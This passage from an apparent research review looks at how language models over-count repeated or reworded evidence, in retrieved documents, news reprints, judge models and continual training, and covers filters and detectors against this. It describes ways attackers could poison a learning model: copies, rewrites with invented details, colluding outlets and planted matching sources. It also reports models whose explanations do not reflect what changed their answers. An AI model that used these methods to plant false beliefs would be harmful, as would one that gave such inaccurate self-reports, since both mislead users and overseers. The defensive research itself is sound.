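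The later lead for paraphrases has other possible explanations. GroupQA averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question, while a paraphrasing model can produce as many as the experiment needs. If the distinct documents ran out early on many questions, paraphrases had more chances to flip the answer. The web passages also vary in quality. An automated judge rated three quarters of them weak, and one document against the economic benefits of diamond mining is only a reference for an article about mining and rice farming in Liberia. Ten rewordings of a relevant passage could easily persuade a model more than a mixture that includes entries like that. Gaps of 6 or 7 points, as for Qwen and Llama, could also arise by chance in two separate samples of 200 questions, although the gap was in the same direction for all four models.

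The evidence that paraphrases of one argument can persuade models more than different arguments is therefore weak. GroupQA better supports the simpler claim that repeating an argument in different words can change a model's answer. The average number of paraphrases needed was well above one, so some answers changed only after a second or later paraphrase that added no new argument. A reader who recognised the paraphrases as copies would have had little reason to change their mind at that stage. Models that didn't know where the passages came from might reasonably have taken them for several people's views, but that wouldn't justify giving them more weight than the same number of different arguments.

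The high flip rates also depend on the evidence being one-sided. With the full mix of documents for and against, the models changed only 10–21% of their answers. When Naphade started with one document on each side and then added more to one side, answers became harder to flip and paraphrases lost their effect sooner. Distinct documents then influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases still sometimes had more influence on the smaller models.

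Asking the models to reason step by step changed their average probabilities by less than half a percentage point. But the prompt placed this reasoning after the answer, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason first, as many current ones do. All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

### Asking a model which document mattered

A user who suspects that repetition has misled a model might ask which document persuaded it. Naphade tested this on 200 questions by asking Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removing each document in turn and measuring how much the model's probability of answering "yes" changed. The model named the right document 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for a random guess among nine.

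The models Naphade examined could usually tell what the documents argued. They noticed conflicts between documents about 90% of the time or more, and matched documents to the side they supported at least 76% of the time. They evidently find it easier to identify what a passage argues than to report how much it influenced their answer.

Removing one document at a time measures influence imperfectly, particularly when documents repeat each other. Suppose four passages make the same argument and any three are enough to change the answer. Removing any one of them has no effect, so the test would rate all four as unimportant even though their shared argument changed the answer. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may also be near-ties in influence between documents.

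*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* gives more direct evidence that a model's account can follow its answer instead of explaining it. Llama-3.1-8B was given a proposed answer to each of 60 arithmetic problems. Before answering, it called the proposal correct 58 times, and it then adopted the proposal in 28 cases. The researchers repeated the test after replacing part of the model's internal state with the state from a run in which it had not adopted the proposal. The model still called the proposal correct 58 times before answering, but it never adopted it, and afterwards it called the proposal incorrect all 60 times.

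A model can also use a claim that it rejects when asked to check it. In the same paper, Qwen3-32B rejected all of the thousands of invalid solutions to logic problems it was asked to check, but adopted every one when asked to solve the problems with those solutions in view. A sensible explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence that it used the documents sensibly. A better check is to ask the question again without the suspect documents, removing all those that may share a source together.

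### A ranking that repetition reverses

GroupQA contained no source names, so it couldn't test whether a trustworthy source protects a model from repetition. The paired tables of Schuster and colleagues could. Besides government agencies and social media accounts, the researchers attributed tables to invented newspapers and individuals. For 7,440 conflicting pairs, they measured

preference = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A without sources).

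If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when A comes from a newspaper and B from an individual, its preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points. Each pair of tables appeared in both orders, because many of the models tended to choose a table based on its position.

The ranking that best represented all 13 models put government first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media accounts below them. Eleven models preferred both government and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, and preferred any named source to none. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

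The models' explicit judgements of credibility did not always match these choices. Schuster and colleagues compared the two in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139, the model preferred the same source more strongly when asked directly which was more credible. In 38, it showed a significant preference for the other source.

As the opening section described, printing a social media table twice reversed models' preference for government sources, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. For an undecided model, this would raise the probability from 50% to 80%, as if the second printing were a new report with a Bayes factor of 4 rather than a copy with a Bayes factor of 1. Models also usually preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with a source.

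The ranking was sometimes weak. Gemma-3-4B preferred government to social media by only 3.4 points, so even a small effect could reverse that preference, and repetition shifted it by 33.2 points. The model preferred government to an unnamed source by 29.6 points, but repetition shifted that preference by 45.9 points. Repetition had the most influence when neither side had a source name, so naming sources did reduce its influence somewhat.

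Telling models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, using the original model's answers when each table appeared once as targets. The training gave 20% of the weight to matching these targets when nothing was repeated and 80% to matching them when tables were repeated.

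| Gemma-3-4B | Before | After training, with a prompt about credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Effect of repetition, government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |

Training reduced the effect of repetition by nearly four fifths, even though the training examples used only newspapers and individuals. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for a government source over an unnamed one. But this training teaches a model to disregard a second copy of a claim, not how much weight to give a second independent source. Schuster and colleagues also caution that the training may not carry over to realistic documents, which differ in style and plausibility.

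### What the models may be counting

The table experiment suggests that models respond more to how often text appears than to how many sources support it. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* found similar behaviour in ordinary documents. Four copies of one passage shifted the choices of six models by 9–52 points. When three of those models wrote their own answers in a separate test, copying changed the leading answer by 16–21 points.

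Part of the effect comes from layout. As the previous section reported, wrongly splitting a group of records added 10–33 points to its influence, but it also added headings and separators. A stricter comparison gave every prompt six record slots and the same length, and varied only how many slots contained the text. The gain fell to 0.6–13 points but was still positive for all four models on both sets of questions, in every version of the comparison.

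The same paper simulated a marketing campaign by rewriting one set of claims about an invented product in four styles. Presenting these as four records instead of one made three models 10–27 points more likely to favour the product and the fourth, Mistral-7B, 4 points less likely. The results also depended heavily on the order of the records, so these figures poorly predict the outcome of any particular search.

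Naphade and Schuster et al. both compare their results to the illusory truth effect in people. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested the comparison by repeating posts in a simulated social media feed and asking models to rate them for truth and other qualities. The results varied so much that a single explanation is unlikely to cover all four models. Gemma-3-4B rated repeated posts higher only on truth. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on everything, which suggests a general preference for familiar text. Llama-3.1-8B rated them slightly truer but lower on some other qualities. GPT-5-nano, the newest of the four, did not rate them truer and showed mild scepticism towards them.

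Repetition matters much less when no document contradicts the repeated claim. Ross and colleagues asked four small Llama and Gemma models about fictional events, giving them one to five documents that all supported the right answer. Extra copies and paraphrases rarely changed accuracy by more than 3 or 4 percentage points. Adding documents of different kinds, such as a news story and an encyclopedia entry, raised it by 11–24 points once there were five. *CUE-R* (2026) likewise found that copying a retrieved passage left most of Qwen-3 8B's answers unchanged, though it affected which evidence the model used.

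These experiments measured whether a model could find an answer, not how strongly it believed one. If a model misses the relevant sentence in one document, a differently written document may help by stating the fact more clearly, while a second copy of the first doesn't help. The benefit of variety that Ross and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that the models recognised independent support.

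### How one message changes an answer

The mathematical account in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* makes it possible to say how much a repeated message should add if a model treats it like any other message. The researchers gave models arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, then told them that a calculator or the user had obtained a particular answer, which was often wrong. Let q(y) be the probability the model gave to an answer y beforehand, and p(y) the probability afterwards. If the message proposes the answer v, the law is

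log[p(v) / p(y)] = w × log[q(v) / q(y)] + φ.

φ (phi) measures how strongly the message pushes the model, and w is the weight the model keeps on its initial view. Bayes' rule requires w to be 1, because new evidence should add to the initial view without erasing any of it. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, and it was lower when the answer came from a tool than when it came from the user.

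Suppose a model initially favours the right answer by 100 to 1, and a message supports a wrong answer with a Bayes factor of 20. A Bayesian reader would still favour the right answer by 5 to 1. If w is 0.4, the initial odds shrink to about 6 to 1, and the model ends up favouring the wrong answer by about 3 to 1.

The law treats a second message in the same way, starting from the odds that the first one left. If one message shifts the log-odds by D, then n identical messages should shift them by

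D × (1 − wⁿ) / (1 − w).

With w at 0.4, two messages would shift the log-odds by 1.4D and eight by 1.67D. A Bayesian reader would move by 2D and 8D if the messages were independent, and by D if all but the first were copies. The law therefore predicts that models will double-count copies to some extent and give independent reports too little weight. It fitted pairs of distinct messages moderately well. Their combined effect fell short of the sum of their separate effects by 39–71% of the first message's shift, while the law predicted 47–91%.

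Repeating exactly the same calculator message gave a different result. The table shows the average shift in log-odds towards the wrong answer and the shift predicted from the formula above using each model's w.

| Model | One message | Two | Eight | Prediction for eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 16.5 | 14.9 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.0 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.0 | 25.6 | 24.1 | 59 |
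| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.6 | 25.2 | 28.6 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.6 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 45.7 | 43.6 | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.2 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 24.1 | 25.7 | 25 |

Seven more copies added little or nothing for most models. The law has no term for how one message relates to another, so the researchers infer that the effect of a repeated message depends on what the model has already read. They base their claim that most of the models are sensitive to some source dependence on this inference. The evidence is clearest for the Llama models and Gemma-4-31B, which shifted far less than predicted. It is weak for Qwen3-32B, which behaved as the law predicts, and for Gemma-4-E4B, which kept moving towards the wrong answer.

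The test used identical messages, which are much easier to recognise as repeats than two articles that rely on the same interview. Anyone would also expect a calculator to return the same result twice. A single message had already multiplied the odds by more than a million on average, so they may have had little room to rise further. Distinct second messages did have an effect, but some proposed a different answer, which left more room for a change.

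### Why the experiments disagree

Differences between models can't fully explain why repetition had a strong effect in one experiment and almost none in another, because the effect also varied within a single model. Llama-3.1-70B favoured the repeated table in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, was swayed more by paraphrases than by distinct documents in GroupQA, and ignored the repeated calculator.

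The scale of measurement explains some of the contrast. Moving from 50% to 80% is a change of only 1.4 in log-odds, which would be easy to overlook beside a first message that shifts the log-odds by 15 or more. Repeating the calculator message moved Llama-3.1-8B by 1.0, which is almost as much as 1.4. But it moved Llama-3.1-70B by 0.8 in the other direction, so scale isn't the whole explanation.

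The experiments also differed in how easily the answer could be changed. Schuster and colleagues used two invented facts so evenly matched that a small influence could change the answer, whereas the calculator's first message had usually already determined it. Retrieved documents on a disputed question are more like the evenly matched facts. An experiment that varied both the wording of the copies and how evenly matched the alternatives were would show which matters more.

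Newer models might behave differently, and these experiments include few of them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* included the more recent Gemma 4, but no leading commercial system. Shao and colleagues found that two newer models, Opus and Sol, treated exact copies and paraphrases almost identically, though the task was far more structured than a page of search results.

Retrieved documents can also share sources with the model's training data. A model that learned a false claim from a group of websites could encounter it again when a search returns those sites. The search results would seem to confirm the claim, even though they come from the same evidence the model was trained on. The model might also accept such a claim more readily than an unfamiliar one. In the arithmetic experiments, Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when a message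 proposed it, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers that it rarely produced.

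## News reprints shown to judges and to models that keep learning

News reaches language models through training text and search results, and much of it is copied. Metales and colleagues took a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet in the sample.

Their detector split the opening of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if they shared at least 60% of these runs, then joined linked articles into chains. Most of the 12,243 chains connected only two outlets, but 165 connected more than ten. Because the sample held about 28% of the full collection, it often contained one copy of a story without the others, so the true rate of near-copying is probably higher.

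The researchers also classified 150 of the linked pairs. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers partly checked them. News agencies had supplied the story in 52 pairs, and 40 came from papers with the same owner. Another 22 were syndicated, meaning one outlet had licensed the piece to another, and 8 reproduced a press release. The detector had wrongly linked 27 pairs that shared only standard text, such as a login page. Removing such text left the overall figure at 18.9%.

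Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, found more copying in French online news from 2013. They classed 32.6% of the content as original, and other sites reproduced a quarter of stories within four minutes. The percentage is a share of text rather than of articles, so an article that took half its text from an agency would add to the copied share in the French study but might fall below the 60% threshold. Readers favoured original material, which made up 57.8% of what they consumed. A program that collects articles regardless of readership would therefore gather a higher proportion of copied text than readers saw.

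### Claims about people who do not exist

Metales and colleagues then tested whether copies persuade a judge, a model that decides whether to accept a claim. They used two small models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion), and two larger commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 80 false claims about invented people, such as that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. Each report consisted of an invented outlet's name and one sentence stating the claim. The judge had to answer true or false.

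The claims are false because the researchers had assigned each invented person a different birthplace, profession or other detail. A judge might reject a false claim about a real person because it had learned the right birthplace in training, but for an invented person, the reports are the only evidence. Without reports, the judges accepted at most 1% of these claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the test measures how strongly reports persuade a judge, not how well the judge detects lies.

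| False claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Three wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

When shown three copies of a report instead of one, Llama changed its verdict from false to true on 52 claims and phi4 did so on 55. Neither changed a verdict from true to false. Gemini Pro changed to true on 22 claims and to false on 12, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of copies was clearer when Gemini Pro could also answer "unsure". It accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports.

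These increases alone don't prove double counting, because three journalists who had each checked a birthplace could easily write the same short sentence. The note is a better test because it states that all the reports are reprints of one wire story. A judge that used the note correctly would accept three copies about as often as one report. Llama and phi4 accepted three copies far more often than one report, at nearly the same rates as without the note.

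Claims about real facts were accepted less often. phi4 accepted 7% of the false claims when shown no reports and 24% when shown three copies of a report. But copies also raised its acceptance of genuine updates to facts it had learned, from 5% to 20%, so they did not help it distinguish false claims from real changes.

### More reports, more outlets or different words

Three copies of a report from three outlets contain more repetition than a single report, and they also name more outlets. Metales and colleagues separated these two differences in further tests on the same 80 claims, with three reports for each claim.

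| What the judge saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, with a false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| The same, with a table tracing them to one wire story | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |
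| Copies under the names Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |

Repetition under one outlet's name raised phi4's acceptance from 21% to 62%, and adding two more outlet names raised it to 90%. Llama responded only to the additional names. This is surprising because repetition under one account name did sway Llama 3.2 in the table experiment by Schuster and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks, since a judge could reject the claim instead of choosing between two conflicting tables. Another difference is that Metales and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model.

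Gemini Pro accepted claims more often when the wording varied, while Llama accepted them less often. Phi4 and Gemini Pro accepted fewer claims when identical reports carried famous names, possibly because they treated identical text from three rival news organisations as suspicious. When the reports under those names were worded differently, both models still accepted at least 95% of claims.

Adding copies sometimes lowered the judges' acceptance rates. Llama's acceptance fell from 71% with three copies to 55% with five and 44% with ten, and phi4's fell from 90% to 78% and 50%. For Llama, the longer prompt is a likely cause, because acceptance also dropped to 40% when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. In the same test, phi4's acceptance was 93%. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies ran past the length limit before giving a verdict, and the researchers counted these as rejections.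 Excluding them raises its acceptance to 61%, still well below the 90% it reached with three copies.

The rest of phi4's drop has no established explanation. The model may have treated ten identical sentences as a sign of unreliability, but that would not mean it had estimated how much evidence they contained. Even with a note that all ten came from one source, phi4 accepted 57% of the claims, compared with 21% after a single report. Gemini Pro showed no comparable drop, accepting 86% of the claims with five copies and 85% with ten.

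### Following a note about provenance

Gemini Pro followed the one-source note most consistently, but it did not treat three reprints like one report. It accepted 64% of claims after one report and none after three copies with the note. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person when the note was present. This looks more like a response to a warning than a count of sources. But the forced choice between true and false probably exaggerates the gap. When "unsure" was available, Gemini Pro chose it for 89% of claims after one report and for all of them with the note.

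A judge can follow a note saying that reports share a source without being able to discover this itself. Gemini Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36% when a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites, although nothing in the reports supported the note. A false note could therefore make Gemini Pro reject true news. The opposite false note, which described copies as independent, had no significant effect on any judge.

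The provenance table is slightly better evidence of reasoning about sources. It listed the same wire-story number beside each report, and the judge had to infer that the reports shared a source. With this table, Gemini Pro accepted only 1% of the claims. But the researchers had already traced the reports. To test whether a model can find dependence itself, researchers would give it full articles with clues such as an agency credit or a shared misprint, and no record of how the articles were related.

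Newer models can also rely too heavily on records. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and summary of both standards. In 24 cases, they also saw a record from which the replacement had been deleted, so it listed the old standard as still in force.

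| Outdated citations caught, out of 24 | Documents only | Documents and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Catches also fell when the record contained only the accurate statement that no replacement was recorded. Labelling the record as an unverified note restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that were still in force. Shah and colleagues did not study news, but a provenance record with a missing link could plausibly mislead a judge in the same way, so that it treats a copy as a separate source despite clues in the text.

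### When the repeated text is training data

Unlike copies in a prompt, which affect one answer, copies in training text change a model's parameters and can affect every later answer. In the experiments by Churina and colleagues described in the opening section, a model's preference usually stayed stable over long stretches of training and then switched quickly to a false answer. When all the training text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

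The models mostly replaced correct answers with false ones and did not become more undecided. However, the training text contained only the facts being tested, and a false claim would make up a much smaller share of ordinary training data.

The wording of repeated text also affects how well a model learns from it. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), performance improved up to about 20 exposures to the same text, then fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving up to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

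O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another. When the training repeated each fact as a statement in two fixed formats, the model by the end answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. Rewording a false claim may therefore both hide the copying and help a model learn the claim.

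Signs that a document is unreliable may offer little protection during training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on machine-written documents that supported false claims. The effect was about the same whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. The original model rated many of the documents as highly artificial when asked, yet training on them still changed its answers. *The SMeL Test* (2025) suggests that models are poor at telling sources apart partly because their training text usually lacks information about its origin, so they have to learn the differences mainly from style.

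### A judge that decides what a model learns

One way to protect a model that keeps learning is to have a judge approve each claim before training. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) compared this with selecting claims that the learning model finds surprising. False claims about familiar facts are surprising, so the second method let them through, and the model absorbed 84–93% of the lies it encountered. The judge kept lies out only to the extent that its verdicts were accurate. The researchers also tried admitting disputed claims that matched a trusted source, but when an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies, the system did worse than the judge alone.

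Copying a lie is another way to get it past the judge. To study this, Metales and colleagues simulated thirty days of news for a small Qwen model to learn from. The news contained 400 true claims about invented people, 100 genuine updates to known facts and 171 lies. Half of the true claims came from a single independent source and the rest from two or three. Each lie appeared in one original report and ten copies.

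Simple counting rules worked badly. Accepting any claim with three reports let in every copied lie but only 25% of the truths. Requiring two separate chains let in 57% of the lies and 50% of the truths. The detector caught a lightly edited copy 92% of the time, so it had a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of catching all ten copies. In the other 57% of cases, at least one missed copy looked like a second source. An attacker who sent twenty copies would succeed 81% of the time.

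The researchers' alternative was to keep the judge but show it only the earliest report from each detected chain.

| Judge | Copied lies accepted, all reports shown | Copied lies accepted, one per chain | Truths accepted, all reports shown | Truths accepted, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
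| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

With the filter, every judge accepted fewer lies, and acceptance of truths fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. The filter helped Gemini Flash least because a single report was usually enough to persuade it. Llama's acceptance of truths fell the most because repetition had also been persuading it of true claims.

With phi4 as the judge, the share of lies about invented people that the learning model absorbed fell from 83% to 51%. Once a lie had been accepted for training, repeating it made little difference. With no judge, the model absorbed 86% of these lies when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim once. Frequency mattered much more in Churina and colleagues' work, where true and false versions of the same fact competed in the training text. In the simulated news, the model never saw the true version of a fact that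 a lie contradicted, and it regularly rehearsed claims it had already accepted.

### Reworded copies

The filter failed when the copies were reworded. Metales and colleagues had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash each rewrite 200 articles, and the text detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. In the simulation, phi4 accepted 67% of reworded lies with or without the filter.

The researchers therefore developed a second detector that looks for new details. A rewrite usually keeps the original's names, numbers and quotations, while a journalist who covers the event separately tends to add some. For an earlier report and a later one on a similar topic, they defined

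novelty = details found only in the later report / all details in the later report,

and classed the later report as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4. Suppose an article about a ferry names the ship, its captain, the harbour and the departure time. A rewrite that keeps these four details and adds one passenger's name has a novelty of 1/5, or 0.2, and counts as a copy. A reporter who keeps two of the details and adds four new ones gets 4/6, or 0.67, and counts as a separate source.

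This entity-novelty test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini Flash's and 81% of Llama's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had labelled as independent reports of the same event. The share caught for phi4 fell to 74% when the model was told to invent a few plausible details.

It did much worse on ordinary journalism, recognising only 17% of 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source, such as an agency story. Journalists often add names and figures when they rework such material. The test also ignores what journalists write about the details in a report, so it can't distinguish a minister's confirmation from a denial. And if a reporter rang the harbour to check a story but added only the harbour master's name, the filter would discard the check along with the copied text.

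Finally, the researchers inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them, using the two small models as judges.

| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports shown | phi4, one per chain | Llama, all reports shown | Llama, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
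| Two outlets that collude | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The filter now reduced the share of truths accepted by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama. With the filter, phi4 accepted 9% of lies. This is probably close to the lowest rate the filter could achieve, because about half of the lies were about invented people, and phi4 accepted 21% of those after one report.

The results for rewrites were better than the simulation had predicted, partly because the detector's misses were concentrated on a few articles. In a test with ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, it missed at least one copy for 15% of the articles, compared with the 46% expected if misses were independent. All the reworded lies were in those same 20 sets, and phi4 wrote every rewrite, so other attackers might do better. The result for verbatim copies is partly circular, because the researchers used the same detector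 to find the chains containing those lies. The judges still read only the sentence with the claim, not the whole article.

### Outlets that collude without copying

The filter made almost no difference when two outlets agreed on a lie and each published it in its own article. Their reports are dependent because the same agreement produced both. But neither article is a copy of the other, so a detector that compares their text or details has no basis for linking them. A rule that required two separate chains accepted 99% of these lies.

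The filter can increase the share of lies among the claims a model accepts. For Llama, that share rose from 23% to 30%. The model accepted fewer truths because the filter removed their copies, but it accepted as many colluding lies as before.

Metales and colleagues suggest checking who owns the outlets, when they published, and whether they share errors. Coordinated accounts may also be detectable from their behaviour. Common ownership may appear in a public register, but two separately owned outlets that agree on a story by phone may leave no written sign of it.

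## Two publications from one clinical trial: recognising dependence without using it

Papers about the same clinical trial usually cite its registration number, whereas two outlets that agree on a lie may leave no record of their agreement. A model that reads the papers can use that number to tell which ones share a trial.

In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested whether models recognise when two publications come from the same trial, and whether this affects how they weigh the evidence. One test claim was that erenumab, a preventive drug, reduces migraine frequency in adults with episodic migraine. The model started with the main report of the STRIVE trial. Two later papers could then be added: a new analysis of the STRIVE data, or the report of a separate trial called ARISE. GPT-5.5 always picked ARISE as the independent paper when asked directly,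 but marked the new STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration when it weighed the evidence.

### Two tasks in separate conversations

In the recognition task, the model saw both later papers and chose the one that added independent evidence. Five calls listed the papers in one order and five in the other. In the weighing task, it saw the original evidence plus one later paper, judged how well the evidence supported the claim, and filled in several flags, including one for independent corroboration. Every call was a new conversation, so the model never saw its answer to the other task.

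Krishna and colleagues counted an error whenever the model set that flag for a paper from the same trial. They used the flag instead of the model's numerical support score because a later paper can legitimately change the score by adding detail. But the flag only records how the model classified the paper. A model could set it and still give the paper little weight, so the experiment doesn't measure how much double counting affected the model's confidence.

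GPT-5.5 didn't treat every added document as corroboration. In 45 calls where the added document was an exact repeat, it always treated the document as a duplicate or left its judgement unchanged. It also ignored favourable results about the wrong patients and took account of results that conflicted with the claim. It had difficulty specifically when a new paper reported data that an earlier paper had already covered.

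### Three cases, not fifteen

The experiment covered 14 families, each consisting of one medical claim and its evidence. Only three of the original ten families tested shared trials in isolation, with claims about migraine, asthma and kidney disease. In those three, GPT-5.5 recognised the independent trial every time but made the weighing error in all 15 calls.

Those 15 calls count as only three cases, because repeating the same input five times mostly shows how consistent the model is. Treating them as 15 would be double counting. If 15 randomly chosen families had all produced the error, the true error rate would very likely be above 82% (the one-sided 95% limit). With three families, that limit is only 37%, and even this is a rough guide because the researchers selected the families deliberately.

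The results for the four smaller models are less complete because the researchers rejected any output that broke the required format or misquoted a passage. This removed none of GPT-5.5's 550 main calls but between 70 and 155 of each smaller model's. The table covers the three original families.

| Model | Families recognised in every call | Of these, families weighed correctly | Weighing calls rejected, out of 15 |
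|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 0 of 2 | 5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1 | 0 of 1 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 | none to test | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | none to test | 10 |

Gemma and Llama chose correctly in five of the ten recognition calls for each family, the score a model would get by always choosing the paper in the same position, so they may not have recognised the shared trial at all. Across these three families, there are therefore only three cases in which a smaller model recognised dependence without using it, two from Qwen3-4B and one from Ministral-3-8B.

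### Grouping papers by study

The researchers later added two families, about HIV treatment and lung cancer, and tried a different weighing prompt that told the model to group the papers by trial before judging them and not to count several papers from one study as independent. The table gives the number of errors in five calls with the ordinary prompt and with the grouping prompt.

| Model | HIV, ordinary | HIV, grouping | Lung cancer, ordinary | Lung cancer, grouping |
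|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | all rejected | all rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 5 | all rejected |

With the ordinary prompt, the smaller models showed the gap in three more cases. Qwen3-4B had recognised the independent trial in every call for both families, and Ministral-3-8B had done so for lung cancer, but both models made the weighing error every time in these cases.

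With the grouping prompt, GPT-5.5 still credited the independent trial in every call, so the instruction did not make it dismiss good evidence. The one-source note about news reprints seems to have had that effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Shao and colleagues found that an instruction to count copies once can also weaken the effect of evidence that is not a copy. Llama made no errors on the HIV papers even though it had failed the recognition task for them. A model can apparently weigh a paper correctly without being able to identify the independent one, though this result comes from a single family.

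The grouping prompt also came with labels showing which papers shared a study. For GPT-5.5, the instruction seems to have mattered more than the labels. In a family about a statin, GPT-5.5 made the error in four of five calls with the labels but no instruction, and in all five without the labels. In the kidney family, it stopped making the error when given either a general rule about papers from the same trial or a statement of how the particular papers were related. Qwen3-4B made the error in every call despite receiving the same help.

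A further test used two trials of treatment for septic shock, one of them also called ARISE. The passage most similar in meaning to the original report came from the independent trial, so a filter that grouped reports by similarity, like the one Bara tested, could easily have merged the wrong pair. GPT-5.5 classified all four passages correctly in all 20 calls, but the prompt had stated the rule about shared trials, so the test doesn't show that the model would apply the rule unprompted. The test also covers only one family.

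### What a second paper adds

A second paper from a trial can be worth reading even though it isn't a second trial. Diener, Ashina and colleagues (2021) used data from STRIVE's 955 patients to examine whether erenumab prevented attacks or shortened them, and found that patients had fewer migraine days mainly because they had fewer attacks (*Erenumab prevents the occurrence of migraine attacks and not just migraine days*). Other STRIVE papers add a longer follow-up (*One-year sustained efficacy of erenumab in episodic migraine*, 2021) or results for 232 women with a history of menstrual migraine (*Efficacy and safety of erenumab in women*).

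However, the new analysis uses the same patients, so it isn't independent evidence for the original claim. If the patients who received erenumab happened to be ones who would have improved anyway, both papers would overstate the drug's effect. ARISE recruited different patients, so it would be unlikely to have the same problem.

Double counting would also make the result look more precise. According to a table in *Erenumab for Migraine Prevention in a 1-Year Compassionate Use Program*, the lower dose in STRIVE reduced migraine days by 1.4 a month more than placebo did, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 1.9. Entering that result twice, as if from two trials, would leave the estimate at 1.4 but narrow the interval to about 1.05–1.75. Combining STRIVE with ARISE, which found a reduction of 1.0, gives roughly 1.2, with an interval of 0.85–1.6. The intervals are similarly narrow, but only the second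 reflects additional patients. (The calculation is approximate, partly because the trials measured the effect over different weeks.)

The standard rule in medical reviews is to link all reports of a study and treat the study, rather than each report, as the unit (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024). *Collecting data*, their chapter in the Cochrane handbook for systematic reviews, also warns against discarding secondary reports, which may contain valuable details about how the researchers ran the study. Linking reports can be difficult because papers about one trial may have no authors in common and may even disagree about its results. Clues include registration numbers, funders, locations, doses and the number of participants.

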